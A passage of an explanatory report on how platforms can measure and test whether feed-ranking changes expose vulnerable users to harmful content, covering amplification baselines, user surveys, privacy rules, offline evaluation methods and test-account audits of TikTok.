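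The formula fails if the history contains nothing on the theme, because it would divide by zero. The paper solves this by adding one imaginary item with the label to the history, but the result then depends heavily on how long the history is. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are about dieting. For a user with 99 unrelated videos in their history, the imaginary item makes up 1% of the total, and amplification is +400%. For a user with 19, it makes up 5%, and amplification is zero. New users therefore need a separate measure, such as the plain exposure share.

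When the researchers tried the measure on films and fan fiction, personalised recommendations amplified content warnings less than simple baselines did. Recommending the most popular titles amplified warnings most for films, and random choice did for fan fiction. This is some evidence against the idea that personalisation always leads to more sensitive material. But the systems learned from ratings and likes, which people give deliberately, while video feeds also learn from viewing time. The researchers also looked at only one set of recommendations for each user, so no feedback loop could develop.

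A user's history is a problematic baseline because the feed changes it. If the user in the example keeps getting 12% dieting videos, their history will eventually reach 12% too, and measured amplification will drop to zero even though the feed still has three times as many dieting videos as before. A team can prevent this by using the history from a fixed period before the test.

It can also compare the feed with a different baseline. The table keeps the user's share at 12% and changes only the baseline. The other shares are invented.

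| Baseline | Dieting share in the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| The user's history before the test | 4% | +200% |
| The newest posts from accounts the user follows | 8% | +50% |
| Posts the user says they want | 2% | +500% |
| A random sample of uploads | 1% | +1,100% |
| The current version of the ranking | 10% | +20% |

Any of these figures would be accurate in a headline, but the last row matters most for a launch decision because it shows what the change would do. It doesn't show whether the current feed is already bad, or how increases compound over several launches. Ten such changes in a row would multiply the share by about six, so the team also needs a baseline that stays fixed across launches.

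A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts, is an easy baseline to reconstruct on X or Instagram. It is less useful on TikTok, where most videos come from strangers and the user may have followed some accounts because the system recommended them. Users' stated preferences are closer to what they want, but collecting them requires a survey. Smitha Milli and colleagues used both baselines in a study of Twitter's feed. They found that the company's ranking showed more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did, and that ranking by stated preferences reduced them. It is unknown whether the same holds for dieting videos.

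A team should report the difference in percentage points next to the ratio. An increase from 0.1% to 0.3% is also an amplification of +200%, but it adds less than one such video in every two hundred.

### Asking users what upset them

Someone in the top 1% of users for exposure to dieting videos may be a dietitian who enjoys them. Exposure measures can't distinguish her from someone the videos harm, so a team also has to ask users about their experiences.

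In 2021, Instagram asked users about 22 issues in a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. An earlier survey had concentrated on experiences that broke Instagram's rules, while BEEF also covered other causes of bad experiences, according to internal slides that became public through a court case (Instagram, 2024). One question was whether people had ever felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts on Instagram. They could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No".

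Each person answered questions on five of the issues, chosen at random. Anyone who reported a problem could get follow-up questions about where in the app it happened, how often, what they felt and for how long. The researchers also planned to compare the answers with the company's records, including those of how much "negative experience content" each person had viewed. Linking the two would help a team learn which kinds of posts precede bad experiences.

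Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the previous week because of other people's posts. Across all ages, about 65% of those who reported this problem said they didn't know the person who posted. Some of these strangers were probably celebrities they followed, so the recommender system may have supplied fewer than 65% of the posts.

Instagram also gave the survey to a holdout group of users who had not received its wellbeing teams' changes from the first half of the year. It had planned to survey enough people to detect a difference of one percentage point. Ordinary users reported less exposure to disturbing violence and less trouble posting than the holdout group, but more worry about privacy. Instagram asked only ordinary users about issues that no team was working on, so it could not tell whether the changes had made any of those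 issues worse.

If 20% of users normally report a problem, a team needs about 25,600 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 21%. Because each person answered questions about only five of the 22 issues, that means about 113,000 people per group. This is in line with the almost 240,000 participants reported in *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* by CCDH, a group that campaigns against online abuse. For the same precision in a segment that makes up 2% of users, a random survey would have to be fifty times as large. Choosing the segment first and surveying only its members requires far fewer people.

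Surveys can also detect the effect of a product change. When Meta hid like counts in a test, negative social comparison fell by about 2%, according to the campaign group Fairplay's summary of leaked company research. Following the same people over time is harder. Of about 100,000 people who answered one of Meta's surveys in 2020, about 15,000 answered the second round.

### How far can a team trust the answers?

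Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). He has a point, because people forget, misread questions and disagree about what counts as upsetting. In the BEEF survey, the age question came last and only 67.5% of people reached it, so the age figures leave out everyone who stopped earlier.

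These faults matter less in a randomised test, because if teenagers exaggerate by the same amount on both versions of the feed, the exaggeration cancels out when the team subtracts one result from the other. It doesn't cancel if the new version changes who answers the survey. People who have a miserable time might stop opening the app and never see it, so the team should also compare response rates.

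The wording of a question also makes a large difference. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked American teenagers about TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, most said the apps had neither helped nor hurt their mental health (PetaPixel, *Teenagers in the US Say Social Media Isn’t Particularly Harming Them*, 2026). This is consistent with the 27.4% in Instagram's survey, because a girl can feel worse about herself after seeing a post and still think the app makes little difference to her life. For a launch test, a question about the past week is more useful, because users' overall opinion of the app will hardly change in a fortnight.

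Independent surveys can show which problems a platform should ask about. *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) describes a study by Stanford, the University of Southern California and New York University of 472 Americans aged 13 to 17 and 20 platforms, including email and text messaging. Unwanted contact and sexual advances were most common on Snapchat. Instagram tended to have more content that made teenagers feel worse about themselves, and TikTok disrupted sleep the most. More teenagers had experienced bullying in person than on any platform.

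The sample is too small for precise comparisons. If half of the 472 respondents use a platform and 20% of them report a problem, the margin of error is about five points either way. Users also choose their platforms, so differences between platforms may partly reflect who uses them. A survey like this couldn't detect the effect of one ranking change, but the results suggest that TikTok should ask its users about sleep and Instagram should ask about self-image.

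Some of the same researchers are now building a regular American survey based on BEEF (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026, *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*). Haidt thinks social media is one of the two main causes of the crisis in teenagers' mental health, and Hancock thinks it is one of many causes, but both want figures that don't come from the companies.

### Choosing the segments

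Declared age is the simplest way to divide users, because platforms ask for it when people sign up, but it is easy to falsify. A 14-year-old who claims to be 18 is counted among the adults, where her results hardly affect the average.

Survey answers, which Meta used in its body-image study, are a more direct measure. But most users never answer a survey, and the answers go out of date as people's sensitivity to social media changes.

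Behavioural signals cover everyone and stay current. A team could define a group of users who search for calorie counts, or for whom dieting videos made up more than 10% of what they watched last month. It should use only behaviour from before the test. Otherwise, a new model that shows more dieting videos will push casual viewers over the 10% line, and they will lower the group's average and make the model look better than it is.

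The team most wants to protect people with an eating disorder, but none of these segments is that group. The platform could try to infer who they are with a classifier. Suppose 2% of users have an eating disorder, and the classifier detects 70% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 1,400 people who have one and 4,900 who don't, so nearly four-fifths of its flags would be wrong. If a new ranking raised the dieting share by five points for people with an eating disorder and didn't change it for anyone else, the flagged group's average would rise by only 1.1 points.

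Even an accurate list could leak or end up in the hands of advertisers.

### The privacy rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about people's health unless an exception applies. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A company could therefore break the law by guessing that a user is ill, even if the guess is wrong.

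The best-known exception is explicit consent. A platform could ask users whether it may check their viewing for signs of an eating disorder, but Ruth, who has only recently started skipping meals, might refuse or think the question didn't apply to her. The GDPR also has exceptions for research and important public interests, but these generally depend on a specific EU or national law.

American rules vary by state. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. The company needs consent to collect this information, unless collecting it is necessary to provide something the user has asked for.

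Age raises a milder version of the same problem. To find out which users are really under 18, a platform may have to examine their faces, identity documents or behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors but doesn't oblige them to process extra personal data to work out who is a minor.

A team can reduce the conflict by measuring feeds instead of diagnosing people. It can pick out the top 1% of users by exposure share, or users whose feeds were more than 10% dieting content last month, without guessing about anyone's health. Heavy exposure to dieting videos might still reveal an illness indirectly, so some legal risk remains. The team can lower that risk by reporting only group totals, keeping the list of group members away from the advertising system, and deleting the list after the test.

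A segment based on how many dieting videos people watch can miss those who are ill but watch few. To find out how often this happens, a platform could recruit a few hundred adults with eating disorders through clinics and, with their explicit consent, check how many fall into the segment. If only 40% did, the measure would be missing most of the people it is meant to protect, and the team could try a lower cut-off or add other themes, such as exercise and body comparison.

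## What can be learned before any real user sees the change?

A team that has chosen its measures and segments can start testing a new ranker without showing its recommendations to anyone. However, the stored data only cover reactions to the old feed, and offline methods differ mainly in how they deal with the lack of reactions to the new one.

### Replay

If the platform stores the user's recent history and the candidate posts for each request, a team can run the old and new rankers on the same requests, a method called replay. The team can then label the posts each ranker would have shown and compare the exposure shares in each segment.

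Replay gives both rankers the same users, histories and candidates, so any difference in exposure comes from the rankers. This makes it useful for studying small groups. For example, a team can replay last month's requests from every user whose feed was more than 10% dieting content, without waiting for them to open the app again. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* compared recommenders in a similar way, using the stored histories of 1,000 randomly chosen users from each dataset.

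Replay results can be wrong for two reasons. If the change affects how the system gathers candidates, the stored lists won't match what the changed system would gather, and the team has to gather candidates again from the posts that existed at the time. If engineers trained the new model on data from after the stored requests, the model has already learned from what those users did next, so its choices will look better than they would in real use.

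Even a perfect replay can't show how users would react. Chee and colleagues note that judging a different recommender in their own experiments would require knowing how people respond to films they have never seen. Suppose Ruth saw six dieting videos in one batch, and the new ranker would have shown her eight. She might have watched the extra two to the end or swiped past them. Her next stored request reflects what she did with the six, so the team can't replay the rest of her evening under the new ranker.

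### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates reactions to the new ranker by giving different weights to reactions people had under the old one. ("Policy" is the technical word for a rule that chooses what to show.) It requires the old ranker to have made some of its choices at random, and the platform to have stored the probability of each choice. The simplest version is the inverse-propensity estimator:

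**V̂ = (1/n) × Σ [π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × yᵢ**

- V̂ is the estimated average outcome under the new ranker.
- n is the number of stored recommendations, i numbers them, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- xᵢ is what the ranker had to go on, such as the user's history and the candidates.
- aᵢ is the post it showed.
- yᵢ is what happened, for example 1 if the user pressed "not interested" and 0 if not.
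- π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the old ranker would show that post in that situation, known as the propensity. π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the same probability for the new ranker.

Suppose the old ranker shows a dieting video with probability 0.02, and the new one would show it with probability 0.08. Each stored reaction to the video gets a weight of 0.08 ÷ 0.02 = 4.

In 10,000 similar situations, the old ranker showed the video about 200 times, and the new ranker would have shown it about 800 times. If 10 of the old ranker's 200 viewers pressed "not interested", the estimator counts them as 40, which is correct because the same 5% rate applied to 800 viewers gives 40.

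The estimate is much less certain for a small group. If the stored data contain only 20,000 recommendations to a vulnerable segment, the old ranker will have shown that segment the video about 400 times. At the same 5% rate, 20 people pressed the button, and multiplying by the weight of four gives an estimate of 80 for the new ranker. But the count could easily have been 11 or 29 by chance, and the weight multiplies that uncertainty too, so the plausible range is roughly 45 to 115.

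Posts that the old ranker rarely showed make the estimate even less reliable. If the old ranker showed a post with probability 0.0001 and the new one would show it with probability 0.05, the weight is 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500. Suppose 999 stored recommendations have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 500. A standard formula, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², gives the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative, which here is about four. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what one person did.

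Teams often cap the weights to prevent this. With a cap of 10, that one person no longer dominates, but the estimate is calculated as if the new ranker showed the post a fiftieth as often as it would. The cap therefore understates the effects of the posts that the new ranker promotes most. If the old ranker never showed a post, there are no reactions to reweight.

Sequences of posts are even harder to evaluate because the weights multiply. If each of ten posts in a row is four times as likely under the new ranker, the sequence has a weight of 4¹⁰, or just over a million. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for frequent reactions to single posts, but the harm discussed here comes from repeated exposure.

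### Simulation over many rounds

A simulation uses assumptions about how users would react in place of real reactions. The team creates thousands of artificial users, with tastes based on stored histories, and gives some of them a vulnerability, such as watching dieting videos for 30% longer than other videos. In each round, the ranker chooses posts, the users react according to a formula, and the ranker learns from their reactions. After many rounds, the team checks whether exposure to harmful content is still rising in any segment.

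Suppose dieting videos start at 3% of a user's feed. The old ranker follows the simple feedback-loop model, so each round multiplies the odds of a dieting video by r, the user's relative engagement. The new ranker responds more strongly to engagement and multiplies the odds by r².

| User | Old ranker, 1 round | New ranker, 1 round | Old ranker, 10 rounds | New ranker, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
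| No special interest (r = 1) | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Slight interest (r = 1.1) | 3.3% | 3.6% | 7.4% | 17% |
| Strong interest (r = 1.3) | 3.9% | 5.0% | 30% | 85% |

A replay would show only the one-round differences, which are at most about a percentage point. The simulation shows that the same change could eventually fill some people's feeds with harmful content.

But the result depends on how quickly the simulated users get bored. If they tire of dieting videos at 20% of the feed, both rankers level off there, and the new one gets there sooner. A team should run the simulation under several assumptions about boredom. If exposure keeps rising under all of them, the new ranker is probably dangerous. If it keeps rising under only one, the team needs to find out whether real people behave that way.

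Chee and colleagues built an earlier simulation of this kind. After a user chooses a harmless film, the model updates their tastes like this:

**next tastes = 0.15 × original tastes + 0.5 × the chosen film + 0.35 × current tastes**

Harmful films have half as much pull, 0.25 instead of 0.5. The researchers chose these numbers rather than measuring them, but they also tried others. When they strengthened the pull back towards users' original tastes, the choice of recommender mattered less.

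Random recommendations did worst in this simulation. For action films, they led users to a harmful choice 16.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the best method. In this model, users can find harmful films only outside the recommendations, and they look there when the suggestions bore them. The comparison may therefore not hold for a feed that itself recommends the harmful content, such as dieting videos.

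### RankAid

In May 2026, Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues published a simulated test of RankAid, a method that re-ranks recommendations for people at risk of suicide. It adjusts each film's score after an ordinary recommender has predicted the user's interest:

**new score = predicted interest − 0.2 × vulnerability × risk + 0.2 × vulnerability × comfort**

All the quantities run from 0 to 1, and the score can't fall below zero. The researchers asked a language model, Qwen 3.5, to act as a clinical psychologist and rate the risk and comfort of 3,882 films from their titles, genres and plot summaries. It labelled 18% of them harmful and 48% therapeutic. *Copycat*, a thriller about a serial killer, got 0.70 for risk and 0.30 for comfort, while *Toy Story* got 0.05 and 0.85.

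If a user's predicted interest is 0.60 for *Copycat* and 0.40 for *Toy Story*, *Copycat* normally ranks higher. At maximum vulnerability, *Copycat* falls to 0.52 and *Toy Story* rises to 0.56, so *Toy Story* ranks higher.

The researchers then raised every user's vulnerability from 0 to 1 and looked at the top ten recommendations. They measured accuracy with NDCG, which is higher when the films a user rated best are nearer the top and equals 1 when the order is perfect.

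| Vulnerability | Harmful films in the top ten | Therapeutic films in the top ten | Accuracy (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

Harmful films disappeared from the recommendations, and accuracy fell by almost a third. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues consider that loss acceptable for the sake of safety. It may well be for someone in a crisis, but anyone the system wrongly classed as vulnerable would also get less accurate recommendations.

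The 0% result is partly circular, because the same language model supplied the ratings that determined which films RankAid pushed down and the labels that determined which films counted as harmful. If the model misjudged a harmful film as harmless, RankAid could recommend it and the test would still count it as safe. The researchers also set the vulnerability by hand, whereas a real platform would have to estimate it. The test shows that the formula can remove labelled films from a list, but it does not show whether removing them helps anyone.

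### Users played by language models

Formulas like these leave out most of what people do, so some researchers simulate users with language models instead. They give the model a user's profile and a page of recommendations, then ask what that user would do next.

These simulated users can predict average effects quite well. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing extra news to some of 13,835 simulated users of X, and compared it with the results of an experiment that gave real people more news on YouTube. For each percentage point of news added to the feed, news rose by 1.36 points as a share of what the real people watched. For the simulated users, the study measured news as a share of likes, comments, reposts and follows. The rise per point was 1.33 when each feed of 40 posts had two extra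 news posts, and 1.11 when it had four.

That is a close match, especially since the two studies measured different behaviour. But the simulated feeds didn't adapt to the users, so the simulation couldn't test a feedback loop. Moving news to the top of the feed had a far larger effect. Li and colleagues advise treating this result with caution because language models may give extra attention to whatever comes first in a long text. A simulated test of moving dieting videos further down could exaggerate the benefit for the same reason.

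*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Łajewska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Amazon to predict the results of 40 past A/B tests of marketing designs with simulated users. The simulated users picked the better design in 15 of the 20 tests that measured clicks and 16 of the 20 that measured subscriptions. The researchers had left out tests with unclear results, which would have been harder to predict.

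The simulated users did this well only when they saw both designs side by side and scored each. When they saw one design at a time, they were right in 40–45% of tests, no better than guessing. Real users of a feed see only one version of it, so a method that depends on comparison suits feeds less well than advertisements.

Predicting what one person will do is harder than predicting an average. *AlignUSER* (2026) tested language models on records of real online shopping sessions. GPT-4.1 predicted the exact next action 21.5% of the time, and a simulator trained on human behaviour was right 52.9% of the time. These sessions typically ran to only a few dozen steps, so according to the paper, simulating social media feeds may need further features, such as a lasting memory.

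*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also found that training helped. In one set of real viewing records, the appeal of further videos grew for the first 6.7 minutes of a session on average and then declined. A language model that hadn't been trained on the records didn't reproduce the decline. Training it on them enabled it to do so and cut its average error in predicting viewing time per session by 70%.

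Xu and colleagues then reordered the videos in each session to mix the categories more evenly. The simulated peak came after about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, which suggests that variety might make it easier to stop. Nobody has checked this with real viewers, and the researchers used the same model of addiction to train the simulator and to judge the result. They also point out that a company could use such a simulator to keep adults watching longer without tiring them.

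Simulated users seem least reliable as stand-ins for the vulnerable users who matter most here. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated film viewers became less choosy when told to be heavy users. Even when only two of the twenty films on offer suited them, this instruction raised their average satisfaction from 3.1 to 6.5 in one simulator. Real heavy users tend to give lower ratings than light users. A simulation might therefore overstate how satisfied a vulnerable user would be after an evening of dieting videos.

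Studies of AI assistants have found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely got frustrated realistically, and gave more positive feedback than the real people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that using simulated users hid differences between demographic groups. Earlier research cited in *SAGE* (2025) suggests that language models imitate majority groups better than minorities, and may use stereotypes when told to play a minority member.

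These studies cover news, shopping, films and assistants, not eating disorders. Before trusting a simulated Ruth, a team would have to compare her with real people in her position. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) notes that many studies skip this kind of comparison and only ask human raters whether the behaviour looks plausible. For now, simulated users are better suited to choosing between early ideas than to showing that a feed is safe for a vulnerable group.

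### Asking people what could go wrong

Replays and simulations measure only what somebody has thought to measure, so a structured review can help find harms they miss. Engineers describe the planned change in plain language to clinicians, moderators and people who have experienced the relevant problems. The group then lists ways the change could hurt each user segment. The team turns every item into a test, with a segment, a measure and a limit, before anyone sees the results.

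Suppose the change gives more weight to viewing time. The review might produce a list like this, with limits the team would have to choose.

| Possible harm | Segment | Test and limit |
|---|---|---|
| People who linger on dieting videos get many more of them | Users whose feeds were over 10% dieting last month | Replay: the share rises by no more than 0.5 points |
| Recovery videos lead to videos of extreme diets | Users who watched five or more recovery videos last week | Replay: no increase in extreme-diet videos |
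| Betting tips reach someone who is trying to stop gambling | Users who pressed "not interested" on betting posts | Replay: no more betting posts than before |
| A bereaved person can't get away from videos about loss | Simulated users who start skipping a theme they used to watch | Simulation: the theme's share halves as quickly as under the old ranker |

An engineer could probably have come up with the first item, but the last is more likely to come from someone who has struggled to get a theme out of their feed, like the TikTok users who kept being shown mental-health videos.

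Ekstrand and colleagues argue that users and others affected by a system should not only supply ideas but also help design the measures, choose the test data and interpret the results, and should have an equal say in whether the system is ready to launch. They also describe criticism of projects that claim to be participatory after holding a single workshop and collecting comments on a finished design. Asking a language model to play the affected users would be cheaper, but they note that this conflicts with the purpose of including people.

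Even specialists find the measures difficult to interpret, and many harms can't be seen in any one person's feed. The company also has to recruit and pay participants, who may disagree with each other. A large platform runs too many experiments to hold a meeting about each one, but it could review each broad type of change once and run the resulting tests automatically on every later change of that type. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to develop much of this approach, so there is little evidence yet on how many harms it would catch.

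### What each method can rule out

A bad result from these methods is more informative than a good one. If a replay finds that the new ranker doubles the share of dieting content shown to people who already see a lot of it, the team has enough reason to stop, even without knowing how those people would react.

| Method | What a good result can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | An immediate jump in exposure for the segments checked | Growth over later batches, or harm from exposure that stays the same |
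| Off-policy evaluation | A large change in a common reaction that the platform records | Changes in small groups, rarely shown posts, long sequences or unrecorded feelings |
| Simulation with formulas | Runaway exposure under the assumptions tried | Runaway exposure if real people behave differently |
| Users played by language models | Very little without a check against real people from the same group | Harm to vulnerable users, whom the models may imitate badly |
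| Structured review | Listed harms, as far as the resulting tests can detect them | Harms that nobody in the room thought of |

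## What can test accounts reveal?

Test accounts can show how the working app would treat a user over several evenings, which replays and simulations can't. Researchers or their software use a test account to imitate a particular kind of user and record what the feed recommends. If they linger on dieting videos, the real recommender system responds, so they don't have to guess at its side of the feedback loop, though the user's side is still scripted.

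### How the method works

Suppose researchers want to know how TikTok responds to a 14-year-old's interest in dieting. They create an account with that age and write a script for what it searches for, how long it watches each kind of video and whether it presses "like". Software runs the script and saves every recommendation, and people or a classifier then label the videos. A control account has the same stated age, location and equipment, but watches dieting videos for no longer than any others. If dieting videos make up 30% of the first account's feed and 5% of the control's, and other pairs of accounts show a similar gap, the extra time spent watching dieting videos probably caused the difference.

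Control accounts can reveal surprising effects. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) investigated a fear among parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube was steering their children towards Russian. They based their tests on earlier observations of how Kyrgyz children find videos. An account that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer recommendations in Kyrgyz than a control account with no history. Without the control accounts, the researchers could not have seen that showing an interest in Kyrgyz might reduce the number of Kyrgyz recommendations.

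Researchers can also compare test accounts that differ only in stated age to check whether protections for minors work. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* cites a 2025 audit by Xue and colleagues in which TikTok showed harmful content to accounts registered as under 18 at almost the same rate as to adult accounts.

Even recording the videos can be difficult. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2025) studied TikTok's restricted mode for American children under 13, which has no "share" button and so gives no link to a video. The researchers' software noted each video's author and number of likes, then looked for a match on the author's page. It recorded 1,471 views of 485 different videos. Using labels based on American children's privacy law, the researchers judged that 83% of the different videos were not aimed at children. A study of exposure should count views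 instead, because each time a girl sees the same weight-loss clip adds to her exposure.

### Testing a version nobody has yet

Outsiders such as academics, campaigners and the European Commission can test only live systems, so any problem they find has already reached real users.

A company can run the same scripts on a ranker it hasn't released. It connects some test accounts to the new version and others to the current one, on the same days, so that both versions choose from the same uploads. No real user sees the new recommendations. The company should keep the accounts' activity out of its training data, or the ranker will learn from the scripts.

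The company could also give its test accounts months of viewing history copied from users who had agreed to this, whereas an outsider's accounts usually start with none. If dieting videos increased, engineers could check which prediction had raised their ranking. An outsider sees only the finished feed and may lose accounts along the way. One account was suspended during the audit described next.

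### Thirty accounts and a week of mental-health videos

In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether TikTok distinguishes between people who express distress and people who look for help. They ran 30 new accounts with American internet addresses during the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for phrases such as "depression help". Each account watched 14 of the results for 10 to 15 seconds apiece.

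Every account then scrolled through 40 For You videos a day. For the accounts that reacted to content, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, used a screenshot of each video to classify whether it was about mental health. This took about five seconds, so these accounts watched every video for at least seven. Ten of them then watched mental-health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest, while another ten did the opposite. A third group of ten watched every video for six to eight seconds. None of the accounts liked a video or followed anyone.

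The researchers also used the model to label mental-health videos as potentially supportive or potentially harmful. The table gives each type as a share of all the videos shown to the accounts.

| Behaviour | First searches | Mental-health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingered on mental health | Distress | 45% | 27% |
| Lingered on mental health | Help | 45% | 18% |
| Watched everything equally | Distress | 20% | 19% |
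| Watched everything equally | Help | 16% | 13% |
| Skipped mental health | Distress | 13% | 12% |
| Skipped mental health | Help | 11% | 9% |

The recommendations depended much more on what the accounts watched than on what they had searched for. Among the accounts that lingered, the first search did not change the number of mental-health videos, although accounts that had searched for help got more supportive videos and fewer harmful ones. Compared with lingering, skipping reduced mental-health videos by about three-quarters, but potentially harmful ones by only about half.

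The paper also gives a higher rate of harmful videos for the accounts that lingered, about 42% of their For You feed. This can't be reconciled with the 18–27% in the table, because the figures are supposed to differ only in whether they include search results, which made up about one video in twenty. The lower figures are more plausible, because a feed that was 42% harmful would have had almost no room for the supportive videos that the researchers also found.

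The largest categories of harmful videos were "toxic positivity", which dismisses real distress with good cheer, and videos that encourage people to diagnose themselves. TikTok's rules probably permit most of these. A smaller category covered videos that show, explain or glorify suicide or self-harm, many of which would probably break the rules. The researchers did not sort the videos by whether TikTok allowed them, so it is unclear how much of the 27% was permitted and how much was banned.

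All the accounts received similar amounts of mental-health content on the first day. The amount fell sharply on the second day for accounts that skipped it or watched everything equally, then stayed low without reaching zero. The researchers conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. But every account made such a search, so the study had no control to show how many mental-health videos a new account gets without one.

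Labelling errors could also explain some of what remained. When a person checked 100 of the videos, the model had caught all those about mental health, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were about mental health. These percentages would fit a sample in which the model flagged 19 videos, 12 of them correctly, and so wrongly flagged about 8% of the videos on other subjects. Correcting for that error rate would lower the share of mental-health videos from about 12% to 4% for accounts that skipped them, and from 45% to 41% for accounts that lingered on them. The gap between the two would still be large, but the evidence that skipping leaves many mental-health videos in the feed would be much weaker.

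The harm labels were even less reliable. Their F1 score, which combines missed videos and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier, was 64.5%. False alarms could inflate one of the paper's more alarming results, that nearly every daily session included at least one potentially harmful video. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of videos, 87% of forty-video sessions would contain at least one false alarm.

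The researchers acknowledge that their labels were modestly accurate, that four search phrases can't represent everything people mean when they look for help, that real users can swipe away in less than seven seconds, and that a week with new accounts may not reflect a feed someone has used for years.

### The Looks Trap

The campaign group CCDH published *The Looks Trap* on 19 November 2026. It concerns "looksmaxxing", an online trend in which young men try to become as attractive as possible. This can mean skincare and exercise, but also extreme diets, unregulated drugs and deliberate injury.

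*TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a test in which researchers registered six TikTok accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. The accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building for two hours, and received 6,781 recommendations. TikTok showed one account harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another suicide or self-harm content within five. By the end, it had shown five of the six at least one post about suicide or self-harm.

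In the second hour, about 70% of recommendations concerned body image or looksmaxxing, and CCDH judged that about 25% broke TikTok's rules. The two groups overlap by an unknown amount, because some rule-breaking posts may have been about other subjects, such as self-harm, so permitted posts about appearance made up between 45% and 70% of the feed. Some were probably ordinary fitness advice, but a boy who dislikes his body might still find it hard to watch so many.

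A company should keep these two results separate because they call for different remedies. If a quarter of the feed breaks the rules, moderation is failing, and better detection should remove those posts for everyone. It would not affect the permitted posts, and only a change to the ranking could spread those out.

The widely quoted figure of one rule-breaking post every 29 seconds depends on how fast the accounts scrolled, which was about one post every six seconds. If his feed contained the same proportion of rule-breaking posts, a boy who watched each video for 20 seconds would see one every 80 seconds.

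Suicide and self-harm recommendations rose 19-fold from the first hour to the second. Antipov (2026), in *Опасный ролик каждые 29 секунд. Комплексы 13-летних оказались отличным товаром*, reports that recommendations of dangerous looksmaxxing practices tripled. However, CCDH's campaign page about the investigation, *Eight Minutes. That's All It Took*, reports that the 19-fold rise followed a simulated worsening of the boys' anxiety about their bodies. The rise may therefore reflect a change in the script as well as another hour of the same behaviour.

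TikTok replied that such targeted behaviour does not reflect how real teenagers use the app, and that six accounts cannot represent all of them. It also pointed to its safety settings for teenagers and the keyword filters parents can use.

TikTok is right that the experiment can't show how common such feeds are. It does show that an account registered to a 13-year-old could get one within two hours, despite the protections that TikTok mentioned. TikTok could find out how common they are by using its own records to count the real 13-year-olds whose feeds are mostly about appearance.

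### What limits these tests

A scripted account can favor one theme much more strongly than a person would. In the UCLA audit, the accounts that lingered watched mental-health videos for about 32 seconds and other videos for about seven, a ratio of 4.6. The user in the earlier dieting example had a ratio of only 1.3. In the simple feedback model, a theme that starts at 3% of the feed would reach 39% after two rounds at a ratio of 4.6, but only 5% at a ratio of 1.3. A test with an extreme script shows how far the feed can go, but may be a poor guide to what an ordinary user with a mild interest would see.

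Scripted accounts can also engage less than a vulnerable user would. Ruth might search for calorie lists, save them and return to the same creator every night, but the UCLA accounts did nothing like that after the first day. She might also become sadder or more preoccupied with food as she watches, and a script doesn't reproduce that change.

Results from a small number of accounts depend heavily on chance. If five of six accounts receive a self-harm post, the true proportion for that script could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. Plan International UK, a children's charity, also used six TikTok accounts in a test reported in Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’*. It described the feeds as "clearly gendered" within 20 minutes, with unrealistic beauty standards for girls and misogynistic videos for boys. The test is a useful warning,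 but six accounts are too few to estimate how often this happens.

The UCLA team used five accounts for each combination of search and behaviour. If accounts with identical scripts typically differ by 10 percentage points, comparing two groups of five can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. The gap between lingering and skipping was well above that, but several of the smaller gaps in the table were not.

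Tests are hard to compare when they label content differently. CCDH's 2022 report *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes* reported harmful content every 39 seconds. That figure counted content that CCDH considered harmful, while the newer figure of 29 seconds counts posts that CCDH judged to break the rules. The scripts differed as well, so the two figures don't show that TikTok has become worse. One useful feature of the 2022 test was that it compared standard accounts with ones designed to seem vulnerable.

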